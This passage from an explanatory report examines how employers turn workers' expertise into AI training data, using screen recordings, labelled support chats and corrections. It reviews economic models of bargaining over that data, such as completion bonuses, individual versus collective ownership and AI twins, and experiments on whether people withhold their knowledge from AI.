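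Recordings still leave out most of the reasons behind the clicks. *OmegaUse-SOP* (2026) addresses this by adding a stage after the demonstration, in which the user fills in domain knowledge and the details that vary from case to case, so that the agent can adapt the procedure instead of only replaying it. The company needs the worker's cooperation again for this stage.

Some employers record their staff directly, as Meta does, but developers can also learn from videos that have no record of clicks and keystrokes. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) trained a separate model to infer these from changes on the screen, then applied it to 39,000 YouTube videos of people working on computers. This produced 1.52 million steps of training data, which raised an agent's success rate on a standard test from 9.3% to 15.8%. Both figures are very low by today's standards, but an employer could use the same method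 on old training videos or recorded screen-sharing meetings, even though the people in them could not have known that they were teaching an AI.

### Conversations labelled by result

Support centres keep written records of customer conversations, along with measures of how each one went. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examines the best-documented system built from such records, at a large software company.

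The system's developer began with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that its answers resemble them. The examples were customer conversations labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave more weight to conversations by the company's top performers. The developer then trained the model further to favour answers that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents, and to avoid unprofessional language.

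A system that learns by comparing good conversations with bad ones can pick up habits that the best agents couldn't list themselves. For instance, top agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. The system can learn this habit without anyone noticing it or writing it down.

The labels limit what counts as good work. If a company measures speed and the share of problems solved, an agent who spends an extra half hour teaching a customer how to avoid future problems looks slow. The system also learns only associations. It learned that phrases like "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" go with good results, but cheerful agents may do well for other reasons. When the training data contained too few conversations on a topic, the system offered no suggestion.

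Agents teach this kind of system by doing their jobs, and they can hardly withhold their best methods. Managers at the company estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, so an agent who did so would have lost money immediately. Workers might well refuse to share their conversations if asked. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, professionals who agreed to let AI reuse their work released their conversations less often than their finished output or written reasoning. But a company that already stores the conversations may never ask.

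### Corrections and grading criteria

Once a system produces drafts, a company can tune the model directly on the versions its staff have corrected, as in the customer-support example from Ekelhart and colleagues. Developers also use a less direct method, in which people rank several answers to the same question. A second model learns from these rankings to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model until the second model gives its answers high scores.

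The claims handler could also write grading criteria that list what a good decision letter must do, such as cite the right clause and consider whether the customer could have seen the leak. Software could then score thousands of drafts against her list, and the company could train the system to score higher, so a day of her work could affect cases she never handles. AI developers also hire outside professionals to write and apply such criteria.

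Someone other than the person whose knowledge a system holds can correct it. With COLLEAGUE.SKILL, a user who remembers the departed colleague can type "he would not say that", and the software records the situation, the wrong response and the right one. If the correction concerns the work itself, the software rewrites that part of the skill and keeps the old version so the user can restore it. Zhou and colleagues warn that such corrections can carry the editor's own bias or make a disputed matter look settled.

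A correction shows that the worker found the draft inadequate and usually what she would have done instead, but not why, unless she adds an explanation. Drafts that she leaves unchanged are harder to interpret. The support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 38% of the suggestions they received, on average, but an agent may accept a suggestion because she thinks it is excellent or because she wants to save some typing. A company that treats every accepted draft as a good one will train its system partly on drafts that workers accepted in haste.

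Corrections depend on the worker's goodwill more than recordings or transcripts do, since she can always let a mediocre draft through. They also take time. Caixin Global describes a Stanford student, Xu Kejia, whose internship at a Chinese technology company was supposed to involve writing animation scripts. Her real task was to teach an AI to write with a human touch, which often took longer than writing the script herself. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some support centres had already assigned their most skilled agents to review AI suggestions and supply better ones. Those agents know they are improving the system, but agents who only edit suggestions while a customer waits may not know that anyone keeps the edits.

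### What the customer-support study found

The company in the study sells business software to small firms in the United States. Its 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes. The company gave the AI assistant to 1,636 agents, mainly between the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The assistant suggested replies and linked to internal documents, and agents decided what to send.

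Agents had to take a three-hour online class before they could use the assistant. Only two people taught the class, and managers avoided sending a whole team at once, so colleagues on the same team got access at different times. This let the researchers compare how an agent's results changed after she got the assistant with how results changed over the same months for agents without it. Managers may have picked stronger agents first, since those who got access had already been solving more problems per hour. Comparing each agent with her own past removes such steady differences. The researchers also repeated the analysis using the date when each agent's team first got access, which an individual's performance should affect less, and found a larger gain. In a small pilot, agents whom the company picked at random improved by a similar amount.

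On average, agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour. They had been solving about two per hour, so they solved one extra problem every three hours or a little more. The gain appeared in the first month and lasted until the data ended. Chats became almost four minutes shorter, and customers were about as satisfied as before. The 14% figure that still circulates comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 draft.

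The least skilled fifth of agents, ranked by speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction before they had the assistant, solved 36% more problems per hour with it. The most skilled fifth solved about as many per hour as before. They handled slightly more chats but solved a slightly smaller share of them, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents in their first month also gained the most, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

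The wording of the chats suggests that the weaker agents were coming to resemble the stronger ones. The researchers measured how similar the two groups' messages were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The score stayed at 0.55 without the assistant and rose to 0.61 with it. They treat this as only suggestive, because the topics customers raise also affect the wording.

The strongest evidence that the agents themselves learned comes from software outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still finished chats faster than they had before they first got it. The effect was small after one month of use and clear after three, and it appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. This is what one would expect if people learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.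 However, outages were rare and the chats during them may have been unusual, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The top performers therefore supplied much of the training data and got little back. The assistant mostly offered them their own methods, and it may have distracted them or tempted them to accept a quick answer instead of finding a better one. The company paid agents for chats handled and problems solved. The study mentions no payment for the examples their conversations contributed, and it had no data on individual pay. Managers thought bonuses might have risen for a while, but they also said that companies commonly raise the targets once too many agents reach them. Midvale's machinists had faced a similar practice. The top agents also lost part of their advantage over their colleagues, but the data do not show whether their pay or prospects suffered for it.

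The study has two limits. Its assistant ran on GPT-3, several generations behind the models in the SkillsBench tests, such as GPT-5.5, and it helped agents but did not replace them. The study estimates that the company could have answered the same number of questions with 12% fewer hours of work, but it has no data on whether the company hired fewer people. Easier and better support might also lead more customers to ask for help. Newer agents with the assistant were less likely to quit, though the company may have given it to people it expected to stay.

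Replacing the human agents would require software that can finish a job unaided, and the SkillsBench tasks come closer to testing that. With the best available skills, AI agents passed about 61% of the time. A company could hand over such work only if it could tell which tasks had failed, about two in five, and that would require an automatic check or someone who knew the job. Newer models will pass more often, which will make checking quicker but the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

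### What happens to the system when fewer experts use it

In the customer-support study, the top agents' conversations helped train later versions of the assistant. These agents followed its suggestions more and more, at the same rate as everyone else, even though the quality of their conversations fell slightly. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions learn from conversations that the earlier versions partly wrote. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that a model trained this way would become worse at solving new problems.

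They looked for such a decline and did not find one. Agents who got the assistant later, and so started with a more recent version, gained as much in their first month as early users had. But the data cover a short period in which the company's products and its customers' questions were fairly stable. The decline would appear first when something changed, such as a new tax rule or a new version of the software, because the old conversations would then contain wrong answers and somebody would have to find the right ones.

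The problem might stay small. The evidence from outages suggests that the assistant was turning novices into competent agents, who could then supply good conversations themselves. The automatic method in *Skill∞* improved its skills beyond the human-curated ones without more help from experts, at least where software could check the results. But the assistant can only train novices if the company keeps hiring them. If the company stops because the assistant works well, it loses both the experts and the people who would have become experts.

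The difficulty is greater for a company that has already let its experts go. An expert's former colleagues can type "he would not say that" only while they remember him and his job stays roughly the same. Ford could rehire its veteran engineers only because they were still available and willing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to reward people for contributing to a model's training, since agents now produce training examples as well as solve customers' problems. The company already identifies its top performers to give their conversations more weight in training, so it knows whom it would have to pay. The amount is harder to settle, because the software would probably work about as well without any one agent's conversations, which are a small part of a large collection.

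## What economic models say about the bargain

The price of a worker's help in training AI depends on what she and her employer could each do without the other. Since 2025, economists have tried to work out this price with models that start from a few stated assumptions and calculate what a self-interested employer and worker would do. Several of the results reverse when a single assumption changes.

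### Why training a replacement can raise pay

*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) builds on a theory that Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. In that theory, employers can't watch everyone all the time, so they pay more than they need to fill the job. This makes the job better than anything else workers could get, and the fear of losing that advantage, called the worker rent, keeps them working.

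Gans and Landry add software that learns the job from whoever is doing it. The worker can cooperate by working in a way the system can learn from. She can shirk, so that she produces nothing and the system learns nothing. Or she can obstruct by doing the whole job but withholding information from the system. For example, she serves every customer but handles the awkward ones on a phone that nobody records.

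Dismissal becomes a weaker threat in this setting because a worker who cooperates also loses her job once the system has learned it. Shirking risks dismissal, but it also delays the software's takeover of the job. Dismissing a worker does not interrupt the training, since the firm immediately replaces her with an identical one.

As an invented example, suppose that the effort of working properly is as bad for her as losing 300 a month, and that the firm has a 10% chance each month of catching her if she shirks. Without AI, she will work as long as a 10% risk of losing the job's rent is worse than the effort, so the rent, added up over all the months she expects to keep the job, has to be at least 3,000. Now suppose that if she cooperates, the system has a 5% chance each month of finishing its training and replacing her. Her monthly chance of losing the job is then 10% if she shirks and 5%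 if she cooperates. Because shirking adds only five percentage points of risk, the rent has to double to 6,000 to keep her working.

The same calculation for other training speeds gives this:

| Chance each month that training finishes | Rent the job must carry | Extra pay each month while the job lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3,000 | almost nothing |
| 2% | 3,750 | 75 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 300 |
| 8% | 15,000 | 1,200 |
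| 9% | 30,000 | 2,700 |

A worker's extra pay is what she earns beyond the amount needed to match her best alternative and compensate her for her effort, ignoring interest. When she trains her replacement, her monthly extra pay rises because the job will be shorter and the firm must also give her more extra pay in total. Gans and Landry therefore conclude that a worker whom the firm employs to train her replacement is better off than she would have been without AI.

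The bottom rows of the table show two odder results. A system that learns slowly can create a job that would not otherwise exist, because the firm will pay someone more than her output is worth if she is also building it an asset. A system that learns quickly can eliminate a job, because the firm won't pay the higher wage and hires nobody. That job should be counted as lost to AI, even though no worker trained the system and it cannot do the work. The firm could presumably save the job by convincing an applicant that it would leave the software switched off, but she would have no way to check.

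A firm that can choose how fast to train the AI may go slowly for either of two reasons. The first is that the worker may obstruct faster training. Obstructing saves her no effort, so she does it only if cooperating is more likely to cost her the job. If the firm has a 4% chance each month of detecting obstruction and training has a 5% chance each month of finishing, she obstructs, and the firm has to slow training until its monthly chance of finishing is 4%. Gans and Landry call this the obstruction limit. The second reason is their rent limit, the speed beyond which training faster adds more to the worker's rent than to the total she and the firm share, which leaves the firm with less.

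The model predicts that nobody obstructs, because the firm has already slowed down enough to make obstruction pointless. This makes the theory hard to test, because an outsider would see cooperative staff and a slow AI project, and might well attribute the slow pace to the technology.

The result about higher pay holds only if the worker knows what she is training and her employer takes that into account when setting her pay. It applies better to someone hired to train AI than to the claims handler, who knew of no plan to replace her. She had no reason to ask for more money, nor the insurer to offer it.

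### What a completion bonus has to cover

Higher wages are an inefficient way to secure the worker's cooperation because the firm pays them every month, whether or not the system is learning. The firm pays a completion bonus only when the training is finished. Suppose the firm in the example promises a bonus of 3,000, equal to the rent that the job carried without AI. Finishing the training then replaces a job worth 3,000 to the worker with 3,000 in cash, so she no longer loses by it. The rent she needs falls back to 3,000, and she has no reason to obstruct the training, however fast it goes. Gans and Landry show that a credible bonus of this size removes both the slow training and the extra pay.

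The same idea applies to someone who already has the job. Suppose the claims handler earns 6,000 a month and her next best job would pay 4,500, so her rent is 1,500 a month. Training the system takes 6 months with her help and 18 months without it, and afterwards the insurer saves 4,000 a month. By refusing to help, she keeps the job for another 12 months, which is worth 18,000 to her and costs the insurer 48,000. If the insurer pays her any amount between those two for her help, both are better off than if she refuses.

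Of the 4,000 that the insurer saves each month, 1,500 is her rent, which moves from her to the insurer. Only the remaining 2,500 is a joint gain, and over 12 months it adds up to the 30,000 between the lowest and highest payments. If the insurer saved only 1,000 a month, it would still want the system, but the delay would cost it 12,000, less than the 18,000 in rent she would lose, so no payment would suit both sides. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, study automation in economies where some jobs carry rents like hers.

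The handler's case differs from the paper's model in two ways that change the amount. She can obstruct without risk, whereas a worker in the model might be caught. Her job also ends after 18 months whatever she does, so she can protect only a year of rent. In the model, a worker who obstructs without being noticed keeps the job, so the bonus has to match the whole rent. If the handler could hold out for five years instead of 18 months, her refusal would be worth 81,000 to her and cost the insurer 216,000.

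The bonus in the model leaves the worker only as well off as she would have been without AI, and the firm keeps the entire gain. For the handler, that bonus would be 18,000, the bottom of the range. Whether she can get 30,000 or 40,000 depends on how well she bargains, and probably on whether the insurer knows about the 4,500 job. A worker who expected her employer to offer only the minimum would prefer the higher wages to the bonus.

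All of this assumes that the handler believes the promise. Gans and Landry concede that a believable promise is hard to arrange, since the firm gains by denying that a particular worker's cooperation completed the system. If the handler thinks she has an even chance of being paid, she needs a promise of 36,000 to make up for the 18,000 she gives up. If she thinks the chance is one in three, she needs 54,000, which is more than the insurer gains by getting the system early. An insurer that meant to pay would lose money on that promise, though one that didn't could still make it.

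"Finished" is also easy to dispute. The handler was still changing one draft in thirty when the insurer laid her off. An employer could stop just short of the contract's threshold, or dismiss her the month before. Paying on a fixed date would avoid that dispute, but as long as she stayed in the job, she could withhold what she knew and still collect. A sturdier contract might pay when the system passes an agreed test on old claims or when her job ends, whichever happens first. A company that plans to automate one department after another also has more reason to pay the first group properly than a company with only one claims office, because its other workers are watching.

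### Bargaining after the system has learned

The worker in Gans and Landry's model agrees her pay before the AI system has been trained. Cullen and colleagues study what happens when she has to negotiate again afterwards. Their model has one firm, several workers and two periods. In each period, the firm agrees a wage with each worker, who then decides how much of her knowledge to use. The knowledge she uses is her output, which the firm records. In the second period, the firm owns an AI system trained on what all the workers contributed in the first.

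In this model, the firm cannot write a contract specifying which knowledge a worker must supply, because it doesn't know what she knows. It also cannot commit in the first period to what it will pay in the second. The completion bonus depends on the kind of promise that Cullen and colleagues rule out, so much of the difference between the two papers is due to their assumptions about whether employers can commit to future pay.

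In the second period, the firm and the worker divide the output she adds beyond what the AI system could produce in her place. If she can produce θ, the system could produce α, and her share in the bargaining is γ, then her wage is γ(θ − α), or zero if the system is at least as good as she is. For example, if she produces 100 and the two sides split evenly, she earns 50 without AI, because the firm would get nothing if she left. If the system could produce 60 without her, she adds only 40 and earns 20.

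She still has the job and does it better than the system. Even if the system never handles a claim, she loses 30 because the firm can fall back on it when they negotiate. In the outcomes that Cullen and colleagues compare, the firm employs everyone in both periods. Their model therefore describes how a worker can lose by training a system that never replaces her, and it does not predict layoffs.

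The next table applies the model's rules to one of many workers who do identical jobs. It assumes, for simplicity, that any one worker's records are enough to train the system and that each side gets half of whatever they divide. Each entry gives the totals for the two periods, with the firm's share counted per worker.

| Who controls the work data | If the system could produce 60 in her place | If the system could produce 120 |
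|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train AI on it | worker 100, firm 100 | worker 100, firm 100 |
| The firm, and workers don't realise | worker 70, firm 130 | worker 50, firm 170 |
| The firm, and every worker hides everything | worker 50, firm 50 | worker 50, firm 50 |
| Each worker separately | worker 70, firm 130 | worker 50, firm 170 |
| All workers together | worker 100, firm 100 | worker 110, firm 110 |

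If workers don't realise what the records are for, they work as usual in the first period and are in a weaker position in the second. The firm benefits greatly from this arrangement, which is roughly how most companies operate now.

Workers who understand that their data will train AI have a reason to withhold it. In the extreme case where hiding costs them nothing and they hide everything, they produce and earn nothing in the first period, and the second period is the same as it would be without AI. Everyone, including the firm, ends up worse off than under a ban. The firm would have done better to promise never to train on the data, if workers had believed it. In the middle column, these workers also end up with less than workers who did not know about the training.

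That result depends heavily on treating knowledge and output as the same thing. Gans and Landry point out that the ways of withholding knowledge that workers mention most, such as talking off the record and writing thinner documentation, need not reduce what they produce. If the handler can decide every claim properly while keeping her reasons to herself, the first period goes on as normal and no system threatens her in the second. She and the firm then end up with 100 each, as they would under a legal ban. The firm loses only the system it might have built, which matters a lot if the system could have produced 120 and very little if it could have produced 60. So withholding probably does less damage to the wider economy than the model's worst case implies.

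It is also hard for workers to keep withholding what they know. Cullen and colleagues show that a worker has less reason to hide her knowledge when her coworkers have already revealed a lot, because sharing it then does little further damage to her pay, while hiding it still takes effort. If one person's records are enough to train the AI, one worker who shares them can make it pointless for the others to hold back.

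Gans and Landry mention a model by Wang and Wong in which AI learns from employees as they work, and the employees cannot prevent it. This seems to fit the customer-support agents whose chats the software company stored automatically. An employer in that position does not need to buy cooperation, so neither a bonus nor higher pay would follow from the theory.

### One worker's records weaken another's position

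The American workers whom Cullen and colleagues surveyed most liked the option of letting each worker decide whether the firm may use her data, and charge for it. In the model, this ends the withholding, since a worker who can sell her records has no reason to make them worse. But the table shows that workers who own their data individually earn no more than workers who never knew the firm was using it.

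Workers can get less for their records by selling them separately than by selling them together. Suppose that two claims handlers own their records, and that an insurer can build a system worth 70 with either handler's records or one worth 100 with both. If the handlers negotiate separately, the insurer can tell each that it already has the other's records, so hers would add only 30. An even split of that gives each handler 15, or 30 in total. If they sold their records as a package, the insurer could build no system without them, so an even split of the full 100 would give the handlers 50 in total.

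The more alike the two sets of records are, the worse the handlers do by selling separately. If either set alone is enough to build a system worth 100, neither set adds anything to the other, and both handlers sell for nothing, whereas a joint seller would still get 50.

Economists call this an externality, an effect of a deal on someone who had no say in it. Each handler considers what her own records will fetch and ignores that selling them makes her colleague's less valuable. In the full model, the sale also lowers the colleague's wage. Cullen and colleagues prove that when at least three workers have identical skills and any one person's records are enough, individual ownership leaves every worker strictly worse off than if nobody collected the data. This holds even if the workers have all the bargaining power. The September 2025 draft containing the proof is labeled preliminary, but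 their March 2026 abstract repeats the conclusion about ownership.

Collective ownership removes the externality because the firm cannot use one worker's records against another. If the union and the firm fail to agree, the firm has no workers and no data. In the table, workers earn the same under collective ownership as under a ban when the system would produce 60, because the firm has no use for a system that produces less than its staff. When the system would produce 120, the workers and the firm both earn more than under a ban because they share the extra output. The firm would still prefer to own the data itself, as long as its workers don't find out.

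The argument against individual ownership assumes that workers' records are substitutes, which fits customer-support agents who all answer the same questions better than workers who know different things. Suppose one handler understands building defects and another understands the insurer's contracts with builders. Either set of records alone makes a system worth only 10, but both together make one worth 100, so each handler adds 90 to what the other supplies. If they sell separately, each gets half of that, or 45, for a total of 90. If they sell jointly, they get only 50, so the union would be a bad deal for them. But if they sell separately, the insurer keeps only 10 and might decide not to build the system. The best arrangement could therefore differ between a call centre and a small team of specialists.

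### Friction inside the union

The model treats a union as a single seller whose goal is its members' total earnings. Real members would have to divide the money, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that high-skilled and low-skilled workers' data can differ greatly in value.

Suppose ten support agents together can provide records for a system worth 100, and without the best agent's records it would be worth 60. Selling on her own, she could get 20, half of the 40 her records add. The union gets 50 for all ten, and if it divides this equally, she receives 5 and would be better off leaving. The other nine could pay her 20 to stay and share the remaining 30, which might still be more than they would earn separately, but they could also outvote her and keep the equal split.

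Top performers and weaker workers want different things from the system. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied helped the weakest support agents most and did little for the top performers whose work had trained it. A vote on whether to release the data would therefore let the people who benefit from the system set the price of other people's expertise. A union could weight payments by contribution, but it would have to measure those contributions, which is hard for the company too.

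Another problem is that, in the model, hiding knowledge takes effort but sharing it takes none. That's roughly true of someone whose screen the company records all day, but the handler had to work to write her six pages of exceptions. If ten workers split half of a system's value equally and her pages add 10 to that value, her share rises by only 0.5, so she may well write two pages instead. Paying workers individually for good explanations would help, but it would reopen the argument about whose knowledge is worth what.

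The joint seller also needs to be able to withdraw the data if talks fail. The calculation assumes the firm has nothing to fall back on if talks fail in the second period, although by then it has collected, and perhaps already trained on, the records from the first. Ekelhart and colleagues observed that companies have no reliable way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model. The model therefore fits a union that negotiates before the recording starts, but if the union begins two years later, the firm may keep much of the benefit whatever the two sides agree.

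### Training a copy of oneself

A worker can also train AI because she wants to use it herself. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) models a worker whose employer offers her an "AI twin", a system she can customise to work in her style. She might give it samples of her writing, label her past decisions or rate its answers. The employer sees how much she has trained it and then offers her a contract.

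The employer can see whether a result is good, but not whether she worked hard or let the twin do the job, so it pays her for good results. Suppose that effort costs her 100 per task and raises her chance of a good result from 40% to 80%. For the extra 40 percentage points to be worth the effort, the payment for a good result must be 250. She then receives 200 per task on average, which leaves her 100 after the cost of her effort. In general, this surplus is her effort cost times p/(q − p), where p is the chance of a good result without her effort and q is the chance with it.

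Now see what training does to her. All of these versions would improve results, save effort or do both:

| What the training changes | Payment for a good result | What she keeps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet: 40% without her effort, 80% with it | 250 | 100 |
| Results improve mainly when she works with the twin: 45% and 95% | 200 | 90 |
| The same success rates, but half the effort | 125 | 50 |
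| The twin improves most on its own: 60% and 90% | 333 | 200 |

The numbers are invented, but the rule behind them is Wu and Sundararajan's. Making the work easier cuts her pay because the employer can offer less to get her to do it. Making her and the twin much better together also cuts her pay, because good results become clearer proof of effort. She gains only when the twin's own ability grows faster than their joint ability. The employer can then learn little from a good result about whether she worked, so it has to pay more to make sure she does.

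That last kind of training is also the kind that can end her job. With the improved twin, her effort raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points and costs the employer an average of 300 per task. If a good result is worth 2,000 more than a bad one, her effort is worth 600 and the employer keeps her. If a good result is worth only 800 more, her effort is worth 240 and the employer lets the twin work alone. Before the training, the second employer would have kept her, because her effort added 40 points, which were worth 320 and cost 200. Wu and Sundararajan therefore expect workers to hold back most on low-stakes tasks, where an adequate copy is good enough.

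The models use two properties of a task to predict who will willingly train an AI: whether a non-expert can judge the output, and whether a person can easily improve it by editing. Workers have the strongest incentive to train an AI twin when the output is easy to judge and hard to edit, as in software maintenance. The claims handler's decision letters are easy to edit, and a layman would struggle to tell whether she was right to pay for a leak behind the tiles. By this reasoning, she has little reason to teach the insurer's system well, even if using it would save her time.

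In a two-period version of the model, Wu and Sundararajan found that for workers who don't think ahead, the training with the biggest immediate benefit also carries the greatest risk of building a copy that displaces them. For example, an analyst who teaches an AI assistant to write her weekly report frees up her Friday afternoons, so she has a good reason to teach it well. Under some conditions, even a worker who sees the risk will accept it in exchange for an easier job in the meantime.

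The conclusions about pay should carry less weight than the one about short-sightedness. They assume that the employer ties pay to results on each task, but much office work is paid by a salary that doesn't rise when a report is good. The assumption fits freelancers and support agents on bonuses better. The model also assumes that a person working with the twin always does better than the twin alone. As AI systems improve, this will be false for more tasks, and workers on those tasks would have no surplus left to protect. Finally, in the model, the worker trains the twin before the employer commits to any contract. That describes someone choosing how to set up her own tools better than it describes an employee who has been told to correct drafts.

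### Other employers and other sources of knowledge

These calculations hold conditions outside the firm fixed. If only one insurer automates, the handler's next best job still pays 4,500. If the whole industry automates at once, experienced handlers compete for fewer posts and that figure might fall to 3,500. Refusing to help is then worth 30,000 to her instead of 18,000, so the insurer has to offer more. If the figure fell to 2,000, refusing would be worth 48,000, as much as the delay costs the insurer, and a deal would leave no gain to share. Industry-wide automation would therefore make workers more reluctant to help and less likely to accept a given offer, even with no change in anyone's skills.

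A worker could also sell the same records to more than one employer. This does little for the two handlers whose records are interchangeable, because each buyer can get them to undercut each other. It would help a joint seller, who might collect 50 from each of two insurers if neither demanded exclusive use. But much of what a claims handler knows concerns her own insurer's rules and customers, and only that insurer is likely to buy it.

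Outside data could weaken workers more than anything inside the firm. Collective ownership can keep workers from undercutting each other, but it can't stop people outside the union from supplying data. Suppose the insurer can get a system worth 40 by buying a general AI model and records produced by hired experts elsewhere. Its staff's records now raise the value from 40 to 100, so even a fully united workforce splits a gain of 60 with the insurer instead of 100, and gets 30 instead of 50. If the outside system is worth 100, the staff's records add no value, so the union has no bargaining power.

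Better general models also shorten the delay a worker can impose. If they cut the time needed without the handler's help from 18 months to 9, refusing gives her only 3 extra months. Those months are worth 4,500 to her and cost the insurer 12,000, a quarter of the earlier amounts. She would have done better to negotiate early, before she knew how quickly her advantage would shrink.

This has already gone further in some fields than in others. The automatically improved skills in *Skill∞* beat human-curated ones in software engineering but not in finance or office work. Bridgewater's experts had valuable knowledge to sell, because the model they helped train did far better than general ones. If a general model came within a few points of it, they could bargain only over that difference.

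## Experiments on whether workers hold back

In economic models, workers have a reason to withhold what they know, but the models can't predict how many people will act on it. Researchers have begun to test how many do. Most have asked people to make a decision about a small amount of data, and one team is studying the staff of a real consulting firm.

### A video about where AI gets its skills

Cullen and colleagues recruited full-time American workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each person watched one of two animated videos, both about two minutes long. Both described AI that helps with difficult customers, files expense reports and makes consultants' slides, but only one explained that AI can learn these tasks from recordings of people doing them. Since both groups heard that AI could do office work, any difference in their later answers should come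 from the explanation about recordings.

In the March 2026 version of the study, the researchers offered 971 people a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey data. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 41% of those who had seen the explanation refused, compared with 25% of those who had not. The informed group was also less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay. Based on a rough calculation from the size of the two groups, the true gap in refusals is between 10 and 22 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

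Many participants earn a second income from surveys, and companies are already building AI models that imitate survey respondents. Someone who sold her answers was helping, in a small way, to automate her own side job. People who have just watched a warning may say what they think the researchers want to hear, but here doing so cost them $10.

Still, 59% of the informed group took the money. If workers' records are interchangeable, a firm could probably train its system on the records of six employees in ten. Refusals would hurt the firm more if they came from people who know things nobody else does. The Institute suggests that the experts a firm most needs may also be the most aware of what they stand to lose. That is plausible, but the experiment recruited survey takers, not any firm's top performers.

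The effect on a similar question was small in the September 2025 draft, which had 1,039 participants. The researchers asked whether they could use that day's answers to develop AI. Nearly everyone agreed, and the informed group was only about 3% less likely to. The later experiment offered money and asked about past surveys. Its video also mentioned survey responses as training material, while the script quoted in the earlier draft covers customer calls, screen recordings and slides. People may react more strongly when they hear that the data is their own, but the two versions differ in too many ways to be sure.

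The effects on what people said they would do at work were larger. The researchers asked whether participants would record a demonstration of their skills for their employer, document their work in detail, or accept more monitoring. They also asked people who had work-related material in private messages or personal AI accounts whether they would share it. An index of unwillingness across these questions was 35% higher in the informed group. This is a relative increase, not the share of workers who would withhold. Informed workers were also somewhat more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

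One part of the study bears on the prediction that workers undercut each other. The researchers asked people what they would charge for a 100-minute follow-up survey to train an AI model of them. The informed group asked for $13 (25%) more than the others. The researchers reminded some participants, chosen at random, that someone else's data might be used instead if their price was too high. Among them, the informed group asked for only $4 (10%) more. The percentages imply that the reminder cut the informed group's average price from roughly $65 to $44. The $13 gap was not statistically significant, so this is at most a hint that people who know what their data is for may still sell it cheaply.

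About 70% of the informed group liked the idea of individual data ownership. The researchers could not ask the other group about it, because describing the policy would have revealed what the first video had left out. About 69% would not take any pay cut to get a policy they supported. Almost 10% would give up at least a tenth of their pay for individual ownership, and 8% would do so for collective ownership.

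### Whether anyone reads the notice

Before the videos, only 9.5% of participants correctly answered all three of the September draft's questions about how much AI depends on examples from people. Afterwards, on three new questions, the informed group averaged 1.5 correct answers and the other group 1.0. The video improved the informed group's understanding but left it patchy, and people who fully understood might hold back more.

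However, employers rarely show their staff a video about training data. Most participants said their employer monitored their productivity and communications, but fewer than half had received any formal policy on what data the employer could collect or how it could use that data.

Experiments with the ultimatum game suggest that a written notice about AI training might change how people behave. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) describes five experiments at Washington University in St. Louis with 200 to 300 people each, playing for $1 to $6. Players who believed they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money.

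In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) then let people choose whether to take part in AI training and whether to read how it would use their data. Most agreed to take part, and most did not read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Longer explanations made no difference. Because people chose whether to read, those who did may already have differed from the rest. But if office workers treat a consent notice the same way, a company that discloses its plans in the staff handbook will see much less reluctance than Cullen and colleagues did.

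The game also shows that people don't always respond to AI training by holding back. These players paid to set what they saw as a good example. Some workers might likewise correct an AI's drafts more carefully if they knew it would learn from them, although the players were not training an AI to replace themselves.

### Sharing with colleagues and sharing with software

People have always had reasons not to write down what they know, so a fair test has to compare AI with an ordinary colleague. Song and colleagues made this comparison in June and July 2026 with 61 American professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing, paying them $10 for about an hour.

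Each participant got a problem from their own field. A human-resources specialist, for example, had to decide how to handle a complaint about a manager when the employee who made it had asked the specialist not to file it. A salesperson negotiated a renewal with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the salesperson was allowed to approve. Participants wrote down what they would do, explained why, and answered questions from two coworkers played by a language model. Software turned all this into about 15 points of reusable knowledge, which the participants checked. Participants were then asked whether an imaginary employer could put the material in a shared library of skills. The researchers told 31 people that human professionals would use the library, and 30 that AI systems would.

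Thirty of the 31 people asked to share with other people agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share with AI (76.7%). If the recipient made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2.6% of the time (p = 0.026). The result is fragile, because one more agreement in the AI group would have raised that figure to 5.3%, just over the usual 5% threshold.

A second decision supports this finding. Song and colleagues also asked participants for permission to add the material to a real public library, telling one group that it would become available to people and the other that it would become available to AI systems. In the first group, 28 of 31 participants (90%) agreed, compared with 18 of 30 (60%) in the second (p = 0.008).

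Participants who agreed could choose which of six categories of material to release. For the imaginary employer, fewer people in the AI group released each category, but no single difference was statistically significant. The largest was for written reasoning, which 67% released to AI and 87% to people. For the public library, three categories differed significantly. In the AI group, 43% released their written reasoning, compared with 84% of the other group, and the gaps for finished work and for the reasons behind decisions were also large.

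Most of that difference came from people who refused altogether. Among those who agreed to share, the recipient made no significant difference to any category. Both groups were more guarded about their conversations with coworkers. About 65% of those who agreed to share released these to the imaginary employer, whether a person or an AI would read them. Their main reasons for holding back were that such conversations contain private remarks and make little sense out of context. An employer whose staff were unwilling to hand over their chats would therefore be wrong to conclude that they were protecting their jobs.

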